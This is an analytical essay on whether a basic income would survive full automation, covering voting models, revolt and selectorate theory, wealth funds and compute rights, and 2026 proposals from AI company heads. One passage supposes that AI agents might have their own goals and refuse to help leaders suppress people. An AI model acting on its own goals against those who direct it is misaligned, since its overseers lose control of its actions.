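Recipients may also fight with taxpayers over the total. Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) describes an economy in which a flat tax on earnings pays for an equal grant to everyone. People differ in how much they can earn and choose how much to work. A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar earned, but people earn less, and some stop working.

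Under majority rule, the voter with the median income decides. People who earn less want a higher tax than this voter does, people who earn more want a lower one, and neither side has a majority. The median voter's preferred rate satisfies

ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) = y

where t is the tax rate, ȳ is average income and y is the median voter's own income. The left side is how fast the grant grows as the rate rises, and the right side is how fast the voter's own tax bill grows.

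Suppose, for example, that average income is $100,000 without a tax and falls by $1,000 for each percentage point of tax, with everyone's earnings shrinking by the same proportion.

| Median income as a share of the average | Preferred tax rate | Annual grant per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $0 |
| 80% | 17% | $13,900 |
| 50% | 33% | $22,200 |
| 0% | 50% | $25,000 |

A median voter who earns nothing pays no tax and wants the largest possible grant. Even this voter would not choose a rate of 100 per cent, because nobody would work and there would be nothing to hand out. Cutting the rate from 70 to 50 per cent would raise the grant from $21,000 to $25,000, so recipients and taxpayers would both gain. Below 50 per cent their interests conflict. Raising the rate from 40 to 50 per cent adds $1,000 to the grant but reduces average income by $10,000.

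Because the grant is equal, everyone who earns nothing wants the same tax rate. This is hard to reconcile with Duvenaud's picture of baby birds competing for food, since these people all want more money to be raised for everyone.

Meltzer and Richard leave out capital, so their model needs some adjustment for an automated economy. The owners of machines would take the workers' place in the model and would respond to a high tax by investing less or moving their capital abroad. If they could do neither, an idle majority would gain from taxing away all their income. Some recipients might own a few shares, however, and would want a lower tax on capital than those who own none. Meltzer and Richard similarly observe that pensioners with a lot of property have reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property.

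The change can happen before full automation. If 40 per cent of voters have no work, the median voter still has a job, but about five in six workers earn more. This voter already wants a fairly high tax. Their preferred rate reaches its maximum once more than half of voters earn nothing.

The model describes what voters would want more reliably than what governments would do. It implies that more unequal places should redistribute more, but studies have generally not found this.

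### A rule of equal payments

Meltzer and Richard assume an equal grant. The economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed making equal treatment a constitutional rule. Their generality principle (1998) would forbid a government from singling out groups for special benefits or taxes. A majority could still set the size of the grant, but everyone would receive the same amount and pay the same rate of tax.

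Under this rule, Ana and Ben could vote for $80 each or $100 each, but Cleo would have to get the same. The cycle of proposals would end and the proposer couldn't keep an extra share. No group could lobby for a larger payment than the others, so the ten groups would have no reason to spend their $90 million. The rule has to cover taxes as well as payments, because otherwise a majority could give everyone $100 and then tax only Cleo.

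Equal cash payments do not suit people with unequal needs. Buchanan thought pensions could fit the rule, since everyone expects to grow old. Help for disabled people was harder, because someone has to decide who qualifies, and people have a reason to influence that decision. The person in the earlier example who needs dialysis could rely on universal health insurance, which covers everyone on the same terms although only ill people draw on it. But officials would still have to decide which treatments it covers.

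People might accept equal shares even without a constitution, because they don't know in advance who will be in the majority. In 1979 the political scientist Barry Weingast used this argument to explain universalism, the US Congress's tendency to spread local projects over nearly all districts when a bare majority could have kept them for itself. If each pair of Ana, Ben and Cleo is equally likely to form the majority, each person has a two-thirds chance of $150 and a one-third chance of nothing. That is worth $100 on average, the same as an equal split. Anyone who dislikes risk would choose the certain $100, and people whose lives depend on the payment have a very strong reason to dislike risk.

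This works only while the uncertainty lasts. Once Ana and Ben realise they can form a majority, each can gain $50 by abandoning the equal split. A religious or ethnic group that expects to be in the majority permanently might never want equal shares. A rule that people adopt early and find hard to change therefore protects them better than a habit of sharing.

Equal treatment can also be unpopular in itself. Britain's poll tax, which charged most adults in an area the same amount for local services, led to mass non-payment and helped to bring down Margaret Thatcher. An equal grant is easier to defend than an equal tax, but it would also leave some people worse off if it replaced existing benefits.

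### Who counts as a member

With equal payments, people can still fight over the level, as they do over Alaska's oil dividend, and over who receives anything at all. If Ana and Ben can strike Cleo off the list of citizens, they get $150 each and she gets nothing. They have recreated the first proposal in the table while treating every citizen equally. (Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of many people in recent years.)

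*The UBI dystopia*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a democracy probably couldn't make a basic income universal or keep it that way. In its example, a populist asks an opponent whether migrants and refugees will get the money, and then whether prisoners, sex offenders and draft-dodgers will. A politician who defends a universal payment has to defend paying all of them. Even an uncontroversial condition such as proof of identity would exclude some homeless and mentally ill people who qualify but can't get the documents.

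Governments may be more reluctant to punish people for their opinions. *The UBI dystopia* reports that an hour of searching turned up nobody who had lost benefits just for being a political extremist, though it suggests that taking part in protests may be treated differently. A reader of the post pointed to US Social Security pensions as a payment that is popular and close to universal. Most people expect to live long enough to receive it, and those who reach the minimum age of 62 remain old enough to qualify. A basic income would share some of these advantages if it started at birth and never required people to requalify.

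Children raise a harder problem, because some groups may have many more than others. Suppose two communities of 1,000 people share a fixed $2 million a month, or $1,000 each. One community doubles every generation and the other stays the same size. After three generations the first has 8,000 people and receives eight ninths of the money, and the payment has fallen to $222 a person.

Duvenaud described this to 80,000 Hours as a new "fitness function", meaning that the eligibility rules would determine which groups multiply. He fears that people might have as many children as possible just to keep their group's share. But he said that differences in birth rates between groups matter little over 50 or perhaps even 100 years, which would leave time to change the rules. For example, the state could pay less for each additional child without limiting births directly.

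Digital minds could multiply much faster. Wiblin raised the possibility that people could upload their minds to a computer and then copy themselves. If Ana made 297 copies of herself and each one counted as a person, everyone would get $1 and her copies would collect $297 of the $300.

Some people might nevertheless campaign to admit AI systems. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested too strongly for the company to ignore. Duvenaud expects future systems to attract far more sympathy. He imagines others complaining that an acre of land supports 10 or 100 humans when it could support millions of virtual beings with a better moral claim to the resources. People might then also fight over whether humans should stay on the list.

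Who can vote matters as much as who receives the payment. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most compute could buy the election. They suggest excluding AIs that merely follow a particular person's orders, capping AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. A government could apply similar limits to the payment. It could, for instance, reserve a fixed share of the fund for humans, so that adding a million digital recipients would reduce only the payments to digital recipients.

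### Money and welfare

A payment can be zero-sum in money without being zero-sum in welfare, because an extra $1,000 helps a poor person more than a rich one. Goldstein and Salib use this familiar point to defend taxes and transfers. Economists often model it by treating a person's welfare as the logarithm of their income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare.

| Transfer | Recipient's welfare | Giver's welfare | Total |
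|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 from someone with $100,000 to someone with $10,000 | +0.693 | −0.105 | +0.588 |
| $2,000 between two people with $10,000 each | +0.182 | −0.223 | −0.041 |

In the first case, the poor person's income doubles and the rich person's falls by a tenth. The poor person would need to receive only $1,111 of the $10,000 for the gain in welfare to equal the loss. In the second case, total welfare falls because losing a fifth of a small income lowers welfare more than gaining a fifth raises it.

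The two contests in Duvenaud's argument therefore affect total welfare differently. It usually rises when recipients win money from machine owners, but it falls when equally poor recipients take money from each other, even if nobody spends anything on lobbying. As someone's income approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so on this measure no gain to Ana and Ben could make up for leaving Cleo with nothing. The measure is a simplification, and some philosophers doubt that one person's welfare can be compared with another's at all, but most people would probably reach the same conclusion about Cleo without it.

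Insurance can also benefit everyone, judged before anyone knows who will fall ill. Suppose 1,000 people each receive $12,000 a year, and every year ten of them, at random, need a $50,000 treatment. None of the ten could pay for it alone, but if everyone contributes $500 a year, all ten can be treated. Everyone has a reason to join, even though money moves from the healthy to the sick, and nobody has to produce anything.

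The same is true of public goods, such as clean air or new medicines, which one person can enjoy without using them up. Goldstein and Salib argue that democratic leaders would keep providing them because they need so many supporters. With $100 million to spend, a dictator who depends on 100 people can give them $1 million each. A leader who needs five million votes could offer only $20 per voter, so spending the money on a public good worth $50 to each voter is a better way to win their support. A larger population also makes research cheaper per person, since everyone can use each discovery.

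Volden and Wiseman (2007) find in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* that a stronger shared interest in public goods can lead to less spending on them, because the proposer can win votes with less. Suppose Ana proposes how to divide a budget, and Ben will vote for any package that is worth $100 to him. If he values each dollar spent on a flood wall at $1, Ana has to spend $100 on the wall to get his vote. If he values each dollar at $2, she needs to spend only $50 and can keep the rest for herself.

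Finally, all sides gain from not fighting. If the ten lobbying groups agreed to stop, each would keep $10 million instead of $1 million. The agreement would need enforcement, because when nobody else is lobbying, a group that spends one dollar wins the whole prize. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that all sides gain from redistribution that prevents a revolt.

### Whether recipients can still enlarge the total

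Goldstein and Salib argue, in reply to the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, that specialisation and innovation would still increase the total to be divided. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parties that want as many resources as possible, value every additional unit equally and don't care when they get it. Once two such parties have divided everything, one can gain a unit only if the other loses it.

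Goldstein and Salib point out that speed matters even to perfectly patient parties, because the expansion of the universe puts more of it permanently out of reach every year. Two civilisations that share their inventions can therefore both end up with more. Goldstein and Salib think comparative advantage makes such trades possible even between civilisations with very different abilities.

Duvenaud's interview came before their paper, but his point that citizens would not make the total grow still applies to people on a basic income. Comparative advantage helps Ana only if someone finds it worthwhile to trade with her.

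Recipients might still trade with each other. If Ana teaches Ben the piano for $50 of his payment, both are better off and the state pays out the same amount. A machine that taught for $1 would take most of her pupils, though some people might still prefer a human teacher. Goldstein and Salib add that generous redistribution would keep ordinary people as the main customers of the automated economy, so their choices would still guide what the machines produce.

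Duvenaud suggested that people could also help one another by becoming "more impressive, sympathetic" beings whom powerful AIs would want to include, which might increase everyone's payment. But the same incentive can have bad results when people compete individually. Hillman and Long mention Tullock's report that beggars in poor countries changed themselves to attract more charity.

Even if Duvenaud is right that idle citizens add nothing to output, the gains from insurance, public goods and peace remain, because none of them requires recipients to be productive. Recipients who vote also affect the size of the sum being divided through the tax rate they choose.

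## Models of why people with power share income

A vote on the size of a basic income protects people only if the owners of the machines, and whoever commands the army, accept the result. In most of the explanations economists and political scientists give for why powerful people agreed to share income and political control in the past, the powerful needed something from everyone else or feared them. Full automation would remove much of that need and might also reduce the fear.

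### Revolt and the vote

In the best-known model, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite controls the state and the poor can revolt. Suppose 20 rich people own machines that produce 100 a year, and 80 poor people produce nothing. A successful revolt would wreck some of the machines and cut output to 40 a year, all of which would go to the poor.

If a revolt is certain to succeed, the rich have to offer the poor about 40 to prevent it. They keep 60, which is better than losing everything. If a revolt would succeed only one time in twenty, and otherwise leave the poor with nothing, it is worth 2 to them on average, so an offer of 2 is enough.

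The poor also have to believe the offer. Suppose a revolt would certainly succeed this year, while the army is abroad, but would be hopeless from next year on. It would bring the poor 400 over ten years. The rich promise to pay 40 a year, also 400 in total, but everyone knows they will have no reason to pay once the army is back. The poor can count only on this year's payment, which cannot exceed the year's output of 100, so they revolt. The rich lose everything, and 600 of output is destroyed over the ten years. Economists call it a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later gain by breaking it.

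In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can avoid this by giving the poor the vote while the threat lasts. The median voter is then poor and still sets taxes after the army returns. Goldstein and Salib think democracy could make such promises believable in the far future too, because an elite can take the vote back only with broad consent or through a coup.

This protection depends on coups being difficult. If taxes cost the rich 40 a year, a coup that destroyed 40 of output would pay for itself in a year. In the past, coup leaders also needed soldiers who would obey them and officials who would keep working afterwards. If soldiers and officials were automated, coup leaders would have far fewer people to persuade.

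The calculation also changes if the payment keeps people alive. Suppose the 80 poor people need 20 a year in total to survive. An offer of 2 would feed only eight of them, so the rest might as well revolt, with their one chance in twenty of winning. The rich can pay the full 20 and keep 80, or fight and have a 95 per cent chance of keeping whatever a failed revolt leaves intact. Paying is better for them only if a failed revolt would destroy about 16 or more. Desperate people would therefore have little leverage if they were unlikely to win and could do little damage.

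### Whether fear of revolt spread democracy

Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the vote to more people in Britain in 1832, reportedly said he aimed to prevent the need for a revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this idea across Europe in 2014 and found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed help from NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. However, gun ownership is a rather poor measure of the threat of revolt. In 1989, largely unarmed crowds brought down several communist governments after soldiers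 and police stopped defending them.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, von Knebel gives more weight to what rulers needed from people. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars, when governments wanted large armies and higher taxes, and the vote was a believable way to reward soldiers for risking their lives. He adds that elites resist democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because this limits how much voters can tax them. Owners can't escape taxes on land or data centres, which makes these taxes attractive but also gives the owners more to gain from ending democracy.

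If von Knebel is right, automation could remove the main reason for sharing power even if the threat of revolt remained, because robots would replace soldiers as well as workers.

The size of the payment may depend on more than fear of revolt. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, extends Acemoglu and Robinson's idea by treating redistribution as adjustable, with elites sharing just enough to prevent revolt. He compares countries by their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. Before taxes and transfers, the United States, Britain and Finland had nearly the same coefficient in 2019, between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland.

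This shows that similar economies can share income very differently. It is weak evidence that elites share income because they fear revolt, since fear would explain the difference only if the Finnish elite were much more afraid of a revolution than the American one. Voters' preferences and political institutions probably explain more of the difference.

### Strikes, taxes and supporters

Workers can put pressure on employers and governments without a revolt. Dorrell gives two recent examples in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers later failed to get a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups could stop work that their employers still needed people to do. In Restrepo's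 model of an automated economy, output would fall by as little as 0.1 per cent if every worker went on strike.

The state would also need workers less. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which elites no longer depend on labour. He concludes that they would then have no incentive to support a UBI and might also want to reverse reforms such as public education. "No incentive" is too strong while elections still matter, because politicians who want to win have a reason to please voters, including those who don't work.

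Selectorate theory, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, makes that reason more precise. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half of the selectorate. In an autocracy, it may be a thousand officers and officials, even if ten million people have a formal vote.

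Supporters can demand less when they are easier to replace. If one of an autocrat's thousand supporters helps a challenger take over, the challenger can build a new coalition from any of the ten million potential supporters. The deserter's chance of being included could be as low as one in 10,000, so a modest reward is enough to keep them loyal. A democratic voter who changes sides has about an even chance of being in the next majority, so they can ask for more.

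Goldstein and Salib base their argument that democratic leaders would keep providing public goods on this theory. A basic income differs from a public good because a leader could save almost half the cost by paying only a bare majority. The theory therefore implies that leaders have a stronger reason to provide clean air than to pay people who vote against them, unless the law requires equal payments.

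Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why a leader's incentive to please a large coalition would weaken. One possible reason is that the leader may be able to stay in office without the coalition the constitution requires. If a thousand people who control the automated army could keep a leader in office after a lost election, the leader would need to please only those thousand.

### Whether the threat of revolt would last

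Better surveillance could help a state stop revolts before they start. But Goldstein and Salib point out that technology may strengthen citizens too. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that powerful weapons may become cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. In the example with 80 poor people, such weapons could raise the damage from a failed revolt above 16, so the rich would pay even though the revolt had only a one in twenty chance of succeeding.

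Securing an income this way would give the most leverage to those most willing to kill, and a government might pay off dangerous groups while ignoring everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that leaders could rely on AI systems to suppress the population. AI agents may have their own goals, and if they own very little, they may want redistribution too. Human recipients would benefit only if the AIs wanted redistribution to include humans. Otherwise the AIs would compete with them for the same money.

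Even a successful threat may be brief. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to being poorer. The opportunity lasts for about

(1/γ) ln(Δ/ε)

years, where γ is how quickly people adapt, Δ is the size of the fall and ε is the smallest sense of loss that would still make them join. Ova uses research on happiness to estimate that half the sense of loss fades in 1.4 to 3.1 years. If it starts at eight times the minimum, it has to halve three times, which takes between 4.2 and 9.3 years.

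The formula fits a gradual cut in payments better than a sudden end to them, because people can get used to a smaller home but not to having no food. A state that lowered a generous payment by a few per cent a year might never cause a loss sharp enough to provoke a revolt.

People also need to know that others will join them. Everyone listening to a speech in a city square knows that the rest of the crowd has heard it, but people reading personalised news feeds don't know what others have seen. Ova expects these feeds to make mass action much rarer, because people can share a grievance without knowing that they share it. But if a UBI failed to arrive, everyone would notice on the same day and know that everyone else had noticed. Stopping the payments of a few thousand people would be much less visible, so small groups would be at greater risk than the population as a whole.

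### Rivalry between states

A government that wants to pay a generous basic income may still worry about falling behind other countries. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model how competition affects the way states organise themselves. In their model, forms of society differ in the welfare they offer their people and in their ability to compete with other states. States that compete badly risk conquest or have to copy their rivals. A new technology that makes a much better society possible could still leave people worse off if it also makes possible a society that is less pleasant but even more competitive.

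One of their historical examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so it favoured a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated.

According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Duvenaud sees liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose from this kind of competition, because educated, free citizens made a country richer and stronger. After full automation, paying citizens might not make a country richer or stronger.

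For example, suppose two countries each produce 100, and every unit they invest in machines adds half a unit to yearly output. The first invests 40 per cent of its output and grows by 20 per cent a year. The second invests 20 per cent, spends the difference on a basic income, and grows by 10 per cent. After ten years the first country's economy is about 2.4 times as large as the second's, so it can buy about 2.4 times as many weapons with the same share of output.

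This is much less of a problem if the payment covers only subsistence. If it costs 1 per cent of output, the second country grows by 19.5 per cent a year and is only about 4 per cent behind after a decade. Competition would then threaten the sharing of growing wealth more than it would threaten keeping people alive, provided that land and energy do not become too expensive. A country that falls behind economically also survives unless somebody attacks it.

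Research on earlier periods supports only part of the argument. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two centuries, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. Rivalry could therefore speed up automation, but it would not necessarily make governments take more from their citizens. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the familiar theory that it does, arguing that leaders try to collect as much as they can whether or not they face foreign competition. If so, international peace might not protect recipients' payments.

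Rivalry between states has also helped ordinary people, as the suffrage laws passed around major wars suggest. This benefit depended on states needing many people to fight.

### Why payments might continue anyway

Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, such as the disabled and the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use this to argue that predictions of a collapse may be too fatalistic. They see no law of nature that prevents transfers to people who do not work from continuing indefinitely. (Pensioners are not a perfect comparison, since most workers expect to become one.)

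Their explanation relies on the owners of capital enforcing taxes on each other. Suppose 100 owners each owe 10 in tax. One of them could save 10 by cheating, but the other 99 fund courts that would impose a fine of 30, so each owner is better off paying as long as the rest do. If half of them stopped at once, the courts might run out of money, and then nobody would have a reason to pay.

The arrangement can therefore last without anyone being generous, but recipients have no part in enforcing it. Trammell and Ho point out that charity could work the same way if owners refused to cooperate with anyone who did not donate to the rest of the population. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, because a shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end it. A tax the wealthy enforce on one another is safer mainly because voters and institutions also have some control over it.

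Other writers want to set up the payment before people lose their leverage. *A small sketch of a vital problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting until labour has no bargaining power would be a mistake and that even a much richer society might pay very little. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early would help most with arrangements that are hard to reverse, such as ownership. An ordinary tax law is easy to pass in advance, but a later parliament can repeal it.

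### Winning a generous payment in the first place

Some supporters on the left hope that a basic income would itself give people power. *Debating Basic Income* (2017) argues that a decent income to fall back on changes negotiations at work and at home. Its evidence is Mincome, a guaranteed-income experiment in 1970s Canada, where the payments appear to have reduced domestic violence.

In *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018), Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk criticise the idea that a generous UBI could replace union organising or serve as an essential step towards it. They argue that a generous payment would be very expensive and that those who had to pay for it would resist. Working people would first need a powerful movement to win it, so the payment cannot be the source of that power. They consider the old problem of organising a lasting majority of the working classes more urgent.

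The objection is strongest for a large payment. A small one would meet less resistance, and a government might introduce it to prevent unrest or keep up consumer demand. Recipients might then learn to defend the payment, although one that barely covered food would give them few resources for a campaign.

Full automation creates difficulties for both sides of this dispute. Employees who can afford to quit gain bargaining power only if their employer needs them, and organised workers can win a generous payment by threatening to strike only while employers need their work. Gourevitch and Stanczyk's point therefore supports seeking guarantees early, but it also means that calling for them is not enough without a movement able to win them.

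### Who would control the machines

Giving people some control over capital could make them less dependent on the goodwill of owners and politicians. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A UBI gives the least, since citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies.

A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, also gives the state shares in companies. The state can then vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever those companies operate. If a country's capital earns $1,000 million and 40 per cent of the capital moves abroad, a 25 per cent tax brings in $150 million instead of $250 million. A fund that owns a quarter of the capital still receives $250 million. But the government decides what to do with the money. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services.

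Under universal basic capital, each person receives income-earning assets such as shares. At a 4 per cent return, a person would need $300,000 in assets to receive $12,000 a year. Dividends would go directly to owners without a yearly decision by parliament, though a government could still tax or confiscate the shares. People could also sell their shares and have nothing left, so Trammell and Ho mention limits on sales. After Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply for cash.

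They also ask why the state should provide shares when people could buy them with a basic income. People might save too little because they grew up when they could rely on their labour. Spreading ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership protected neighbours as well as owners. A large fund could invest more cheaply than individuals and buy stakes in private companies that are closed to small investors. And if the basic income covered only subsistence, people could not afford shares anyway.

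Personal compute rights would give each person the use of some computing capacity, which they could use to run AI systems for their own purposes or sell to a company. This might let people contribute to output again, though mostly by owning a scarce input and choosing what to do with it. The right would also depend on access to a data centre that somebody else runs.

Trammell and Ho's most extreme example adds "kill switches" to universal basic capital. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and be able to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. This would give citizens back something like the power to strike. If they could switch off a fifth of all capital, they could reduce output by roughly 20 per cent, 200 times as much as the strike in Restrepo's model. New machines would need switches too, because if the amount of capital doubled and none of the new machines had them, citizens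 could switch off only a tenth of it.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. A hacker or a small group of extremists might use them. Requiring many owners to agree before a shutdown would reduce that danger but leave a persecuted minority unable to act alone.

| Remedy | What citizens control | Premise it removes | How they could still lose out |
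|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Their vote | None | Parliament cuts the payment or excludes them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their vote, including over the state's shares | None for individuals, although the state relies less on taxing private owners | The government keeps or redirects the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | That most people own little capital, and that the state sets their income | They sell the shares, or the state seizes them |
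| Personal compute rights | The use of some computing capacity | That people own little capital and, if they use it productively, that they add nothing to output | The operator denies them access, or compute becomes too cheap to live on |
| Capital with switches | The power to stop machines | That recipients cannot affect total output, in addition to what universal basic capital removes | The state disables the switches or builds machines without them |

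A UBI doesn't remove any of the premises, because the argument is about people who already live on one. The UBI keeps them alive as long as the state pays it. If they owned shares, they could do without the state's payment only if the dividends covered subsistence.

Switches would make politics less zero-sum in one respect, because citizens could make everyone poorer by refusing to cooperate, and so could offer their cooperation in return for better treatment. Equal shares would also give everyone an interest in growth. But groups could still quarrel over who receives shares, and a person with a secure income could still lobby for more.

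### Proposals and laws in 2026

The heads of several AI companies have endorsed some form of redistribution. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes first trying to slow or prevent job losses, for instance with tax incentives for companies that keep their workers and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects long-term income support to become necessary for a large part of the workforce. He suggests a UBI paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option.

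At the same time, his company, Anthropic, published more detailed proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends different measures for roughly 5 per cent unemployment, 10 per cent, and an unprecedented level. At 5 per cent, it would let more people have government-backed capital accounts and allow the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies, which could include Anthropic. Basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing company equity appear only at the unprecedented level, where Anthropic is less certain of the right answer. This order makes sense if governments can act quickly when unemployment rises. But if the owners of AI gain political power in the meantime, the most important proposals would come when they are hardest to pass.

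Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has put more emphasis on ownership. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that every year large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and private landowners pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute cash and shares to all adult citizens. If it kept all the shares, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years. Including land is useful because rents could rise a lot.

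Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. In an earlier blog post, which Dorrell quotes, he warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

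Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, expects a "universal high income". Knight quotes him as predicting that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and that nobody will need to save money because there will be no poverty. Musk predicts abundance here without explaining who would control the payment. Not saving would also be risky, because people would need savings to buy food if the payment were late.

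The economist and former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight also quotes, lists several ways to share the gains, including a sovereign wealth fund that would own half of all AI shares. He thinks the real question is where the political will would come from. Part of his answer is that AI companies need customers with enough money to buy what AI produces. But each company would prefer the others to pay for those customers' incomes, and if machines bought most of the output, companies would depend less on human customers.

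President Trump also spoke in June 2026 about "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public very rich (Fortune, 2026). US law already includes a very small version of universal capital. A 2025 tax act created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, and the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7 per cent annual return, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Invested at 4 per cent, that would pay about $135 a year.

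## Whether withholding a basic income threatens life: arguments from ethics and law

A government that shoots its opponents takes their lives. Most people would say that a government that refuses another country's request for food aid has only failed to help. Stopping a basic income lies somewhere between the two. The state doesn't attack the recipients, but it stops paying them while enforcing the laws that keep them from taking other people's food.

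It also matters who loses the payment and what else they can live on. Suppose that subsistence costs $900 a month, that a basic income pays $1,000, and that most people have no other income. The arguments give different answers in four cases:

- Machines take over paid work and parliament never introduces a basic income.
- Parliament cuts everyone's payment to $800.
- The government stops paying the supporters of an opposition party and continues to pay everyone else.
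- The government stops paying those supporters and also forbids them to own or rent land and tools.

### The owner of the spring

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who generally defended free markets, thought that an owner could sometimes coerce people just by refusing to sell. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he imagined people settling at an oasis because they expect to be able to buy water at a reasonable price. The other water sources dry up, and the settlers then have to do whatever the owner of the last spring demands. But he thought a famous artist who paints portraits only for a very high fee coerces nobody. According to *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, an essay in the journal Reason Papers, Hayek counted withholding a service as coercion only if the service was crucial to a person's existence or to preserving what they most value.

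In *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, the historian Ronald Hamowy challenged the second half of that condition with the example of a guest who badly wants social prestige and a host who will invite him only if he washes all the silver and china. On Hayek's definition, this invitation could count as coercion.

In a 1961 reply, reprinted as *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (1981), Hayek explained that coercion must leave people worse off than they would have been without the coercer's action. Offering something at a high price is not coercion if the offer gives people a choice they did not have before. But the settlers regard the water as something they have a right to count on, so refusing it except on unusual terms makes their position worse. He said the same of the only doctor available for an urgent operation, and he wanted providers in such positions to have a legal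 duty to help even those who could not pay.

Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, thought Hayek was wrong about the oasis. In a chapter republished by the Mises Institute, he treats the spring's owner, like the artist, as someone who refuses to make an exchange.

Hayek's examples give two different reasons for a duty to help. The settlers came because they expected water, whereas a patient who needs an urgent operation may never have met the doctor. People who have relied on a basic income for years and given up other ways of living are like the settlers, while those who never had one are like the patient if only the state can keep them alive. Hayek's view could therefore support a duty to introduce a payment as well as to continue one.

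Coercion in Hayek's sense also involves a demand. Cutting everyone's payment to $800 could kill people, but it would not be coercion in this sense because no individual could get the money back by obeying. If the government cut payments only to the opposition's supporters, they could get the money back by changing sides. Hayek wanted to limit state coercion to general rules that people know beforehand and that apply equally to all. Such rules would allow the equal cut but not the one aimed at the opposition, although a government could get round this by stopping payments to "anyone convicted of unlawful protest". Hayek admitted that general rules could still oppress a dissenting group.

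He had also used a remark about starvation under a state that is the only employer. Econlib (2009) traces it to Leon Trotsky's *The Revolution Betrayed*, which describes Stalin's purges of 1935 and 1936. Stalin advised local officials through the newspaper Pravda not to give work to expelled party members. Trotsky wrote that this meant slow starvation, and that the principle "who does not obey shall not eat" had replaced the old one about work.

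A state that paid everyone's income could do the same without employing anyone. But the Soviet state had also outlawed most private employment, so Trotsky's example is closest to the case where the government bars people from land and tools. A reader of the Econlib post objected that workers could move to another country unless the state closed its borders. Emigration would help less after full automation, since few countries might want immigrants whose work had no market value.

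### Property law and the power to refuse

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that property law itself puts pressure on people. Imagine someone hungry outside a bakery. No law orders them to work, but the law forbids them to eat bread that belongs to somebody else, and the baker will lift that ban only for money. Unless they can produce their own food, they have to obey whoever will pay them. (Amartya Sen later made a related point about famines, in which people can starve because they have no legal claim to the food that exists.)

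Hale thought coercion was everywhere in economic life, but he did not conclude that property was wrong. He thought the coercion ran in both directions, because owners could withhold food from workers and workers could withhold their labour from owners. After full automation, only the owners would still have this power, because they would no longer need workers' labour.

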